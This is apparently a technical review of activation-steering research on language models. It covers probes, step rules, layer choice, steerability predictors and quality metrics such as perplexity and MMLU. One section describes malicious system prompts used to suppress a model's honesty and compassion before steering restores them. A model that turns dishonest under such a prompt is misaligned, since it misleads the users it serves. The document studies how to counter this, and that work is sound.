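They used Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and tried to reduce toxicity, reduce negative sentiment, and switch the output from English to Spanish. They trained a probe at each layer, using 80% of a set of 30,000 comments, reviews or tweets for toxicity and sentiment, and about 2,000 sentences for language. On held-out texts, the middle-layer probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, a little over 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language. They then steered roughly the last two thirds of the layers.

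The test prompts were the first ten words of a text. For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso kept only harmless openings and balanced them so that half had led the unsteered model to a toxic or negative continuation. That left 160 to 186 prompts per model for toxicity and 500 for sentiment. This selection can slightly exaggerate the benefit of steering, because a prompt that produced a toxic continuation once won't do so every time, so even a second unsteered run would look like an improvement. It can't explain differences between thresholds, though, because the prompts were the same for every threshold.

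### From the probe's score to the text

Cheng and Amo Alonso tried narrow target ranges for the probe score, from 0.01 ± 0.01 up to 0.99 ± 0.01. In every model and task, the scores of the steered activations fell inside the range. This follows from the algebra, so the result mainly confirms that the code works.

The text scores are more informative. The share of toxic or negative continuations fell with the target in all three models, but it didn't equal the target, and even the most extreme settings left some toxic or negative text. Language was the only attribute for which the share ranged from almost none to almost all.

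The best range they found was 0 to 0.005. A probability of 0.005 is a logit of −5.3, 2.4 times as far beyond the boundary as a probability of 0.1. At this setting LiSeCo shifts even an activation that the probe already rates as 99% likely to be harmless. The decision boundary has almost no influence, and the threshold acts as a strength setting that the experimenter picks by looking at the output, much like a coefficient. The threshold does still give each activation its own step length.

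At that setting, LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as AcT, a method that rescales and shifts each coordinate so that activations from unwanted examples match those from wanted ones. It was also close to perfect at switching to Spanish. LiSeCo beat ActAdd, a fixed-strength method that adds the difference between the activations of two short prompts, such as "hello" and "hola". That result doesn't show much about the value of a computed threshold, because ActAdd produced strings of repeated tokens at every strength of 1 or more, and the best strength that Cheng and Amo Alonso found for it was 1.

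### When the probe reads Spanish and the text isn't

The clearest evidence of a gap comes from the English-to-Spanish task. Cheng and Amo Alonso took the best range and applied it to kinds of text that the probes hadn't been trained on, with 100 prompts of each kind. A language classifier then gave the probability that each continuation was Spanish:

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
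|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

The guarantee about the probe's score follows from simple algebra, so it holds for any text, though Cheng and Amo Alonso state their guarantees only for text like the training data. When Gemma continued a piece of code, the probe at every steered layer assigned English a probability of at most 0.5%. But a low score for English did not reliably produce Spanish, and Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probes were trained only to tell English from Spanish, so a direction from English towards Romance languages in general would have separated the training data well.

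The code prompts also show how a high score can hide damage. In the example Cheng and Amo Alonso print from Mistral, the model has translated the keyword "if" as "si" and the number 0 as "cero", so the program won't run, but a language classifier wouldn't penalize either change. They still judged that steering on unfamiliar text left naturalness, meaning and style intact.

A second experiment varied which layers they steered. Each cell gives the probability of Spanish, with the perplexity of the text in brackets:

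| Steered layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 (10.6) | 0.46 (10.2) | 0.47 (16.2) |
| Middle only | 0.78 (9.0) | 0.46 (11.1) | 0.57 (8.6) |
| Last only | 0.40 (8.6) | 0.45 (10.6) | 0.42 (7.8) |
| All before layer 8 | 0.80 (14.1) | 0.46 (10.7) | 0.76 (19.5) |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.99 (11.0) | 0.92 (10.6) | 0.99 (11.8) |
| All | 0.99 (21.5) | 0.96 (10.4) | 0.98 (41.8) |

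Half of the prompts in the language test set were already in Spanish, so values between 0.40 and 0.47 probably mean that steering had no effect. If so, steering only the last layer did nothing in any of the models. This is striking because the activation was on the Spanish side of the probe's boundary, and after the last layer the model only converts the activation into scores for the next token. Probes were most accurate in the middle layers, so a less accurate probe at the last layer may be part of the reason.

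Reaching the threshold at more layers can do more damage to a model without improving control. Steering every layer satisfies more probes than steering from layer 8 onwards, but it increased Spanish output only in Gemma, and only slightly. It doubled perplexity in Llama and multiplied it by 3.5 in Mistral.

### A separate strength for each prompt

GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vectors), which Zhang and colleagues published in January 2025, uses the same perpendicular step with a single threshold. It tended to make larger shifts for more toxic prompts.

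They tested it on the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a standard collection and on 1,000 random ones. An external classifier scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 1. The two GCAV columns are for probes trained on labels from the prompts or from the model's replies. Perplexity, computed over prompt and reply together, is in brackets:

| Model and prompts | Unsteered | GCAV, labelled by prompt | GCAV, labelled by reply |
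|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, most toxic | 0.181 (13.7) | 0.123 (8.2) | 0.088 (21.3) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, random | 0.096 (19.2) | 0.067 (9.5) | 0.062 (6.1) |
| Llama-2-7B base, most toxic | 0.415 (6.2) | 0.349 (4.4) | 0.396 (5.5) |
| Llama-2-7B base, random | 0.112 (3.1) | 0.101 (3.5) | 0.100 (3.4) |

The better version halved the chat model's toxicity on the most toxic prompts. On the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harmful text, the same method cut toxicity by 16% with one set of labels and 4% with the other. The rule brings the probe's score to its threshold in both models, so the difference must come from how the score relates to the text.

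The training data may be one cause, because Zhang and colleagues got their contrasting examples by prompting the model for toxic and harmless text, and a base model often doesn't follow such requests. Checking the replies should then have helped, but the probe trained on checked replies did worse on the most toxic prompts, perhaps because the check left too few examples. The prompts may matter more, since a base model tends to continue a text in the style it began in, and every new token can draw on the toxic prompt through attention. Cheng and Amo Alonso similarly noticed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted trait.

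The sentiment results are weaker than the toxicity results. Zhang and colleagues gave the models the openings of 1,000 negative film reviews and steered them towards a positive ending. On the chat model, GCAV succeeded 55.7% of the time, compared with 52.8% for prompting the model to continue positively. On the base model, the rates were 48.3% and 47.8%. With 1,000 reviews, the standard error of such a difference is about two percentage points, so neither gap is convincing. Prompting also gave lower perplexity on both models. The table has no row for the unsteered model, so readers can't tell how much steering added.

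GCAV's rule for several concepts did better than ActAdd in a small test. Zhang and colleagues raised the target strength for sport on the chat model while holding the settings for formality and positive sentiment fixed. With GCAV, the replies became more about sport, and the other two traits stayed roughly level. With ActAdd, which adds the three vectors without correcting for their overlap, the amount of sport hardly changed while formality and sentiment fluctuated. Overlap between the vectors would explain ActAdd's result, but ActAdd also gets its vectors from prompt pairs instead of probes, so GCAV's joint calculation may not account for the whole difference.

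### Better probes under the same rule

If a poor probe limits steering, a better probe should improve it. Gao and colleagues tested this with RAPTOR, which keeps GCAV's rule for the step length but tunes the probe's penalty on validation data. Across six models and six datasets, tuning raised the probe's accuracy at the best layer from 83.6% to 86.6%. It also made the directions more repeatable: when they retrained probes after dropping a random fifth of the data, the typical cosine between two of the resulting directions was 0.90, compared with 0.81 for a fixed penalty. The difference of means was even more repeatable, with a cosine of 0.99, but it was a less accurate classifier.

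Steering brought the probe's output to its target every time but changed the text much less. Gao and colleagues steered continuations of 100 neutral film-review prompts, with three random seeds each, and had a language model rate the results from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced them. The strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with RAPTOR and 2.14 with GCS, an older method that models a concept as a distribution over directions. If these runs used the same target as the paper's others, a probe probability of 0.9999 corresponded to text rated near the bottom of the scale.

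RAPTOR steered better than GCS, perhaps because its direction was better or because its penalty led to longer steps. Gao and colleagues don't give the step lengths for this test, so the cause isn't clear.

The ratings also cover only 160 of the 300 cases, those with valid outputs under every condition. The steered texts in that group scored about 7.9 for quality with either method, but that score is too high if steering caused many of the invalid outputs. The judge's rating for "overall steering success" is also hard to interpret, since unsteered text got 5.61 and RAPTOR's got 6.05.

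In one printed example, Gao and colleagues pushed activations from a neutral prompt towards hate speech until the probe's probability of hate speech was at least 0.9999. The model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society," which is clearly not hate speech. This is a single example, which they include only as a sanity check. Perhaps the probe had partly learned to detect talk about social groups, which is common both in hate speech and in sentences like this one.

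### Why a readable trait can be hard to control

In Cheng and Amo Alonso's experiments, the toxicity probes were more accurate than the sentiment probes, yet steering moved sentiment over a wider range. This shows that a trait that probes detect more accurately isn't always easier to change, though three traits are too few to establish a pattern.

Part of the problem is what the probe is trained to detect. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained theirs on the activation at the last token of a finished comment, labelled by how toxic that comment was. Such a probe detects toxicity in text the model has already processed, not in the text it will generate next. Zhang and colleagues' reply labels come closer to capturing toxicity in upcoming text, which may explain their better results on the chat model.

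Even a probe with suitable labels may point only partly in the direction that later layers respond to. Suppose the log-odds of toxic text change by a quarter of a unit for every unit of the probe's logit, and both probabilities start at one half. Lowering the probe's probability to 0.005 reduces its logit by 5.3 and the log-odds of toxic text by 1.3, so 21% of the outputs are still toxic. Reducing toxic outputs to 0.5% would require a probe logit of −21, a probability of less than one in a billion. This toy model reproduces the main features of the LiSeCo results, in which the output always moves the right way but less than the probe does, and the best threshold is extreme. It assumes that the text responds at the same rate however far the activation moves, which is unlikely in a real model.

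Later layers can cancel the shift, and attention can bring back information from earlier tokens. That would explain why steering one middle layer had little effect on Gemma and Mistral, and why steering many layers in a row worked.

### Perplexity as evidence of quality

Two of the groups, Cheng and Amo Alonso and Zhang et al., use perplexity to show that steering preserves text quality. Cheng and Amo Alonso scored the outputs with Qwen-2.5-3B, a model from a different family, because language models tend to favour text like their own. Zhang et al. scored the outputs of smaller Llama 2 models with a larger one, so that bias is more likely to affect their results.

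The perplexity results also depend on which text is scored. On the chat model's most toxic prompts, GCAV with reply labels raised the perplexity of the prompt and reply together from 13.7 to 21.3, but lowered the perplexity of the reply alone from 74.9 to 71.8. Both measurements used the same texts and the same scoring model.

A more basic problem is that repetition lowers perplexity. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, point out that a neural scoring model can rate repetitive text too highly, because such models are prone to repetition themselves. The unsteered baseline can be repetitive too, so matching its perplexity is weak evidence that steered text is good. In one of Cheng and Amo Alonso's examples, unsteered Llama-3-8B writes three times in a row that a footballer received a life ban for biting an opponent.

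Short replies can make perplexity misleadingly high or low. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method called Arithmetic, which combines the next-token probabilities of several models or prompts. On the base model, it often gave replies such as "What?" and "Me too", and its perplexity rose to 174. They excluded it for that reason, even though it had the lowest toxicity. On the chat model, its perplexity was 6.8, half that of the unsteered model. Perplexity does not measure whether the replies answered the prompt.

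Perplexity wouldn't show whether a steered model can still do arithmetic or recall facts, either. Cheng and Amo Alonso list benchmark tests as future work. The low perplexities they report make it unlikely that LiSeCo at its best setting turns ordinary text into gibberish, but a moderate loss of ability could easily go unnoticed.

Michaelov and colleagues use a stricter test for language switching. A text passes only if a classifier identifies it as the target language, its meaning is closer to the correct ending of a short story than to an incorrect one, and its perplexity is no more than two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language. They measure perplexity with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from only the few before it, so a repeated sentence doesn't become easier to predict each time. The second check is lenient, since a random ending would pass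 about half the time, but together the three checks exclude most of the trivial ways to get a good score.

By this measure, LiSeCo did at least as well as the difference of means on most of the eight models they tested, and it needed much less tuning. This is the best evidence so far that computing the step from a threshold has practical value, although Amo Alonso is an author of both papers. But the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold rule. LiSeCo steered several layers along probe normals with a strength that depended on the activation, while the difference-of-means method steered a single layer with a fixed strength. Any of those differences could have produced the advantage, and Cheng and Amo Alonso's layer experiment suggests that the number of layers matters a lot.

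## Whether class separation predicts the effect of steering

If behaviour changes when an activation crosses the boundary, a trait should be easier to steer when its two classes lie far apart relative to their spread, because a shift of fixed length then moves nearly every activation across. Two studies each tested this on dozens of datasets, and in both the model responded more strongly to steering on the well-separated traits. But these results are averages over whole datasets, and on individual inputs the same steering vector often pushes the answer the wrong way, which crossing the boundary doesn't explain.

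### Steerability and inputs that respond in reverse

The usual measure of success comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used questions with two possible answers, one that matches the behaviour ($y^+$) and one that doesn't ($y^-$), and recorded

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-),$$

where the logits are the language model's own scores for the two answer tokens, not a probe's. They steered with CAA at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged $m$ over the questions at each one, and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the *steerability*. With a slope of 2, raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer by about 7.4. The model may still pick the other answer, since a question that starts at $m = -5$ only gets to −3.

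Tan and colleagues computed the slope for each question separately, on 40 datasets and two chat models. Many slopes were negative, meaning that the vector had lowered the odds of the answer it was meant to favour. In several datasets this happened on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. If half of the questions have a slope of 3 and the rest have a slope of −1, the dataset's steerability is still positive, at 1.

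Answer format accounts for some of these reversals. The answer options were either "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No". Although the training data were balanced, the vectors often worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was one particular token. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit difference in favour of the behaviour and 2 in favour of "Yes". The slope is then 3 when "Yes" is the matching answer and −1 when "No" is, as in the example above. Such biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and very little in others.

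Distance from the boundary can't cause a reversal. A fixed shift $\delta$ changes every activation's probe logit by the same amount, $w^\top\delta$, so an activation that starts far from the boundary may not cross it but still moves in the intended direction. If the odds of the matching answer fall anyway, the later layers must have responded differently to the same shift.

### d′ and directional agreement

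*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, looks for properties of the training activations that predict steerability. It covers 36 of these behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each.

Braun projected each activation onto the straight line through the two class means, which reduces it to a single number, and then computed the discriminability index

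$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the projected classes. Suppose two activations with the trait project to 4 and 6, and two without it project to 1 and 3. The means are 5 and 2, both variances are 1, and $d' = 3$. Now spread the points out without moving the means, so that the activations with the trait are at 2 and 8 and those without it are at −1 and 5. Both variances are then 9, and $d' = 1$.

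The steering vector is the same in both cases, and a coefficient of 1 moves every activation up by 3. In the first case, the activations without the trait move from 1 and 3 to 4 and 6, so both pass the midpoint between the means, 3.5. In the second case, the activation at −1 only reaches 2, and the one at 5 was already past the midpoint before steering. For bell-shaped classes with equal spread, a coefficient of 1 leaves about 7% of the activations without the trait below the midpoint at $d' = 3$, and 31% at $d' = 1$.

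Braun's other predictor is directional agreement, the mean cosine between each pair's difference vector and the steering vector, which is the average of those difference vectors. It is high when the difference vectors point roughly the same way and low when they mostly cancel.

Both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with steerability, the average change in $m$, and the share of questions that moved the wrong way. A typical difference vector was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the difference vectors in a dataset have similar lengths, these ratios correspond to a directional agreement of about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable.

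Part of the correlation with effect size comes from the length of the steering vectors. Braun didn't scale them to unit length, so when the difference vectors point in similar directions, their average is longer and the same coefficient produces a larger shift. The most steerable datasets may have responded more partly because they received larger shifts. The correlation with wrong-way responses is better evidence, since a larger shift doesn't by itself reverse the direction of a response.

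Braun also measured separation along the directions found by LDA and logistic regression. Classes that overlapped on the difference-of-means line had little or no overlap along these directions, even in datasets where steering worked badly. Braun evaluated the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations used to fit them, so this separation is weak evidence about the traits. On the LDA direction, $d'$ was not significantly correlated with $d'$ on the difference-of-means line. A probe that separates its training data perfectly is therefore no sign that steering will work, and LiSeCo's results showed that traits can be hard to control even when probes detect them well on held-out text.

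### When the prompt creates the separation

A correlation across datasets can't show that greater separation causes better steering. Braun suggests both may result from the model having a coherent linear representation of the behaviour. Ideally, one would raise the separation and see whether steering improves. One of the thesis's experiments comes fairly close to this.

In the standard setup, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the answer letter. Braun also built vectors from six other kinds of prompt, all of which added an instruction, worked examples or both to encourage the behaviour in one prompt of each pair and discourage it in the other. These additions raised directional agreement a lot. With an instruction and no answer letter, a vector built from ten pairs usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from the full data.

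Steering didn't become more reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper on the same experiments, found that no kind of prompt clearly outperformed the others. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on between 29% and 43% of test questions.

A likely explanation, at least for the instructions, is that every pair in a dataset used the same two instructions, so the difference between them appears in every difference vector. This shared difference makes the vectors agree and the classes separate, whether or not the later layers use it when choosing an answer. All the test questions used the standard format, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. It still shows that class separation can increase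 without steering improving.

### Four measures on six models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search to six newer models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. For every dataset and layer, they computed the steerability slope on one half of the data and four properties of the activations on the other half:

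- The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 / (\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^+ + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma^-)$, where $\mu$ is the steering vector and each trace adds up the variance of one class over all dimensions.
- Mean alignment is Braun's directional agreement.
- Manifold capacity is higher when the classes remain separable after random projection into fewer dimensions.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the difference vectors really occupy.

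The table gives their correlations with steerability. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, and Spearman's compares only rankings. The last two columns show Pearson's and then Spearman's coefficient for all models together, after removing differences between layers or between datasets.

| Measure | Pearson, six models | Spearman, six models | Layer removed | Dataset removed |
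|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
| Mean alignment | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.07 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.20 |

Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor, but mean alignment had a slightly stronger Spearman correlation in all six models, so the two are hard to tell apart. Their results show that the relationship between separation and steering isn't limited to Llama 2. It also holds after differences between datasets are removed, which suggests that separation can help in choosing a layer as well as a trait. The p-values are less reliable, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and so the many dataset-layer pairs are far from independent.

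In one dimension, SNR equals $d'^2/2$. In thousands of dimensions, it also counts spread parallel to the boundary, which doesn't affect whether an activation crosses. SNR still predicts the effect of steering well, which hints that separation matters for some reason other than crossing. The study didn't include $d'$, so it can't show which of the two predicts better.

Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that class separation predicts the effect of steering because good separation indicates an accurately estimated direction. They generated artificial activations from a known trait direction plus random combinations of other features, then estimated the direction as the difference of means. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions, and only −0.33 with the number of other features active at once. This shows that, in the simulation, separation tracks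 how well the direction is recovered. The simulation has no later layers or output, so it can't show whether steering along that direction affects a real model's output.

### No correlation in open-ended text

Both predictor studies scored the choice between two answer tokens. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) instead steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from pirate speech to sycophancy, while it wrote free text, and used GPT-4.1 to rate how strongly each response showed the target behaviour. Across the behaviours, the correlation between separation and average rating was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. This interval excludes correlations as strong as those in the table for SNR, mean alignment and manifold capacity.

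The contradiction is weaker than it looks because Bas and Novak measured both separation and outcome differently. Their separation score is the difference between the positive and negative examples, not divided by the spread. In the worked example above, that difference is 3 in both cases, while $d'$ falls from 3 to 1. The paper describes the score once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait ratings. For the outcome, they used the rating of the steered text, not its change from unsteered text, so a behaviour that the model already shows scores well even if steering adds nothing. Their result therefore doesn't refute $d'$ or SNR, but neither has comparable support from free text.

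### Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (ICML 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the RAPTOR group, try to explain why the effect of steering varies between inputs. They start from the premise that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and changing one concept disturbs others.

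For a single prompt, they define an axis by subtracting the prompt's activation from its activation with an added instruction to express the concept. A steering vector averaged over many prompts seldom lies exactly along this axis, so it has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the axis moves the output towards the concept. The perpendicular part can help or hinder, depending on how much of the target concept it contains compared with other concepts. In their picture, the axis is the centre of a cylinder, surrounded by sectors in which steering takes effect early and others in which it takes effect late or never. Two prompts can have nearly the same axis but have their favourable sectors in different places.

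They tested the idea on 100 concepts with Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they gradually removed the perpendicular part of the steering vector. When they kept more of it, both the concept and the breakdown in the text appeared at lower coefficients. This fits the hypothesis, but removing part of a vector also shortens it. If the vector's cosine with the axis is 0.5, removing the whole perpendicular part halves the step length, so some of the effect may come from weaker steering.

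In another experiment, Gao, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If the axis determined the response, prompts with similar axes should start to show the concept at similar steering coefficients. They found a correlation of −0.034 between the similarity of the axes and the gap between those coefficients, which is effectively zero. The hypothesis predicts this result, but noisy estimates of when the concept first appears could also produce it, and a language model made those estimates. The finding is compatible with Braun's, because directional agreement can predict how a whole dataset responds without predicting which of its inputs will respond.

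The paper also proves that the axis and the steering vector together don't determine the favourable sector, since different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same axis. It concludes that the uncertainty is intrinsic to steering, but the proof only covers predictions from those two vectors. A predictor that used the prompt's full activation, which contains more information than its axis, might still be able to identify the inputs that will respond in reverse.

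## Shifting every token compared with shifting only those on the wrong side

Uniform steering shifts every token, including those already on the wanted side of the boundary and those unrelated to the trait. Selective steering leaves such tokens alone, which should preserve more of the model's ability if the boundary correctly identifies the tokens that need shifting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, posted in April 2026 and later revised) tests this with three rules that all shift activations along the same probe normal. The figures below come from the revised version except where stated.

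### Three rules along one normal

Let $n$ be the unit normal, $\rho = n^\top h$ a token's projection onto it, and $m = -b/\lVert w\rVert$ the projection at which the boundary lies. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ now be the mean projections of training responses with and without the trait, and $\sigma^+$ the standard deviation of those with it. The fixed rule shifts every token by

$$\delta = \alpha(\mu^+ - \mu^-)\,n.$$

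The other two rules act only on tokens with $\rho < m$. The target rule moves each of them to a set point beyond the boundary,

$$\delta = (\mu^+ + \alpha\sigma^+ - \rho)\,n,$$

and the mirror rule reflects them across it,

$$\delta = 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,n.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ means something different in each rule. The fixed rule with $\alpha = 1$ moves a token by the gap between the class means. The target rule with $\alpha = 0$ moves it to the mean of the positive class, and the mirror rule with $\alpha = 1$ moves it twice as far as the smallest shift that reaches the boundary.

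Suppose the class means are at −3 and +3 and the boundary is at 0. With those coefficients, the shifts are:

| Token's projection | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 6 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| +0.1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| +3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The three rules shift a typical token without the trait by the same amount, but they differ on other tokens. The fixed rule's shift has to be large enough to move the tokens furthest on the wrong side, so it also moves a token at +3 to +9. The target rule leaves that token unchanged, but its shift jumps at the boundary, where a token at −0.01 moves by 3.01 and a token at +0.01 doesn't move. The mirror rule has no jump, because its shift falls to zero as a token approaches the boundary. Any difference in model quality between the target and mirror rules should therefore come mainly from tokens that are only just on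 the wrong side.

In practice the shifts were much larger. Herbster and colleagues used coefficients of 4, 36 and 4 for honesty on Llama. If $\sigma^+$ were 0.5 in the example, the token at −3 would move 24 under every rule, while the token at −0.1 would move 24, 21.1 and 0.8 respectively. A target 36 standard deviations past the mean is less extreme than it sounds, because $\sigma^+$ describes averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens do.

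### How well each rule restored the trait

Herbster and colleagues tried to restore honesty or compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B after a malicious system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) had suppressed it. To train each probe, they had the model respond to 50 scenarios per trait under both benevolent and malicious system prompts, and averaged the activations over each response. They then steered the model under malicious prompts on 112 new honesty questions and 40 new compassion questions. A judge model scored the trait and the coherence of the text separately, from 0 to 100.

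They tried every layer and five to seven coefficients per rule, and picked the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the unsteered model under a benevolent prompt. The table gives trait scores, with coherence in brackets:

| | Benevolent prompt | Malicious prompt | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 (95) | 24 (94) | 75 (89) | 77 (87) | 62 (89) |
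| Llama, compassion | 81 (94) | 25 (88) | 78 (87) | 75 (91) | 71 (95) |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 (95) | 31 (94) | 80 (93) | 66 (92) | 54 (93) |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 (95) | 20 (91) | 71 (95) | 77 (95) | 78 (95) |

All three rules restored much of the trait. The mirror rule was clearly the weakest for honesty on both models, though it did best for compassion on Qwen.

These scores come from steering every position, including the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response tokens, honesty on Llama reached 38 with the fixed rule and 42 with each of the selective rules. The selective rules closed only about a quarter of the honesty gap, even though they put every response token on the honest side of the boundary at the steered layer and the probe had been trained on responses. Much of the benefit of steering every position probably comes from weakening the malicious instruction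 before attention carries it into the response.

### What the shifts cost

On Llama, the unsteered model scored 82.2% on MMLU. At the settings chosen above, the scores were:

| MMLU on Llama | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty steering | about 69 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
| Compassion steering | about 75 | 78.3 | 82.1 |

Under honesty steering, the target rule reduced the model's above-chance score by 29%, and the mirror rule reduced it by 6%. On Qwen, both selective rules kept the score within about 2.5 points of the unsteered score for both traits, while the fixed rule noticeably lowered the score under compassion steering.

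AlpacaEval tests open-ended instructions. A judge compares the steered and unsteered models' replies to the same request, with a correction for length. A win rate of 50% means that steering did no harm. In *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, a post about the same work, the win rates for honesty on Llama are about 42% for the mirror rule and 9% for each of the other rules. On MT-Bench, where a judge grades replies to 80 multi-turn questions from 1 to 10, the mirror rule again stayed close to the unsteered model for both traits, while the target rule did so only for compassion.

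The 9% is worrying because the target rule had passed the coherence requirement, with a score of 87. The coherence judge scored text for fluency, relevance and organisation, which a model can evidently maintain while its answers get much worse.

The mirror rule's small loss of quality is harder to interpret when the rule also restores less of the trait. On Llama it raised honesty to 62, compared with 75 for the fixed rule, and a weaker fixed shift that also reached 62 would presumably have lowered quality by less than 13 points. Herbster and colleagues didn't compare the rules at equal trait scores. They also tried only whole-number coefficients for the fixed rule, starting at 1, so the smallest fixed shift was the full gap between the class means.

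This problem doesn't arise for compassion on Qwen, where both selective rules scored higher on the trait than the fixed rule and lost less ability. A later test on toxicity also supports the selective rules. The three rules restored similar levels of non-toxicity on Llama (85, 83 and 79), but the AlpacaEval win rate was 6% for the fixed rule at the coefficient needed to reach that level, and at least 44% for the selective rules at every coefficient. The trait scores come from layer 26 and the win rates from layer 29, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference in layers alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

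These benchmarks all consist of ordinary questions, on which selective steering with a well-placed boundary would leave most tokens unchanged. A high score therefore mainly indicates that the steering rule seldom acts on ordinary text. It is weak evidence of how well the model reasons when the rule does shift its activations.

### Repetition over a long conversation

A disturbance too small to notice in one reply may build up over a conversation, because the model's steered replies become part of its input for later turns. In the April version, Herbster and colleagues ran ten-turn conversations in which a second copy of the model played a distressed user. By the last turn, about 85% of the sentences under the fixed rule closely resembled a sentence from an earlier turn, compared with 60% under the target rule, 40% under the mirror rule, and 45% for the unsteered model with a compassionate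 prompt. Coherence under the fixed rule fell from 90 to 70.

The mirror rule looks best on repetition, but its compassion score fell from 70 to 55 over the ten turns, while the target rule's stayed at 75. The mirror rule may have led to less repetition partly because it was steering less. The revised version also measured repetition within single replies. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from about 4% to 18% under the fixed rule, rose less under the target rule and stayed flat under the mirror rule. In five-turn honesty conversations, it stayed below 5% under all three rules.

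### When harmless text falls on the wrong side

The target rule's 16-point loss on MMLU shows how selective steering fails. On Llama, the activations of ordinary task text project near or below the honesty boundary, so the rule moves the tokens of a history question far into the honest region, as it would those of a lie.

The probe learned to separate honest from dishonest answers to questions that invited dishonesty. Its training data included no neutral text, so neutral tokens can fall on either side of the boundary. If most of them fall on the wrong side, selective steering shifts most neutral tokens too. For a token at −0.1 in the example above, the stronger settings give a shift of 21.1 under the target rule and 0.8 under the mirror rule. The larger shift fits the target rule's lower MMLU score (65.8%, against 78.9% for the mirror rule) and also explains why its win rate on AlpacaEval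 was no better than the fixed rule's.

The target rule lost slightly more on MMLU than the fixed rule, although the fixed rule's shifts were probably at least as long. The geometry doesn't explain this, but the jump at the boundary might. The target rule moves one token a long way and may leave its neighbour in place, whereas a uniform shift preserves the differences between tokens at the steered layer. Attention depends on those differences, so changing them could do more harm than a longer shift applied to every token.

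The boundary's side effects also seem to depend on the training examples. In the April version, which used different honesty scenarios, the target rule kept scores on all three benchmarks close to those of the unsteered model. Herbster and colleagues then built a new dataset that gave a more effective direction. Llama's best honesty score rose from 65% to 81% on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. The large loss on neutral text appeared in the same revision. Other settings may also have changed between versions, but the results suggest that a direction that changes a trait more effectively can give a worse boundary for deciding when to change it.

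A selective rule therefore harms model quality less when fewer neutral tokens fall on the wrong side of its boundary. One remedy is to lower the threshold until few tokens in a sample of neutral text fall below it. In the example, a threshold of −1 would leave the token at −0.1 unchanged, but it would also miss mildly dishonest tokens between −1 and 0. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* lists the choice of threshold as an open problem. It gives about an 80% chance that selective rules substantially reduce the loss of ability, but only about a 40% chance that they can run permanently without calibration for each deployment.

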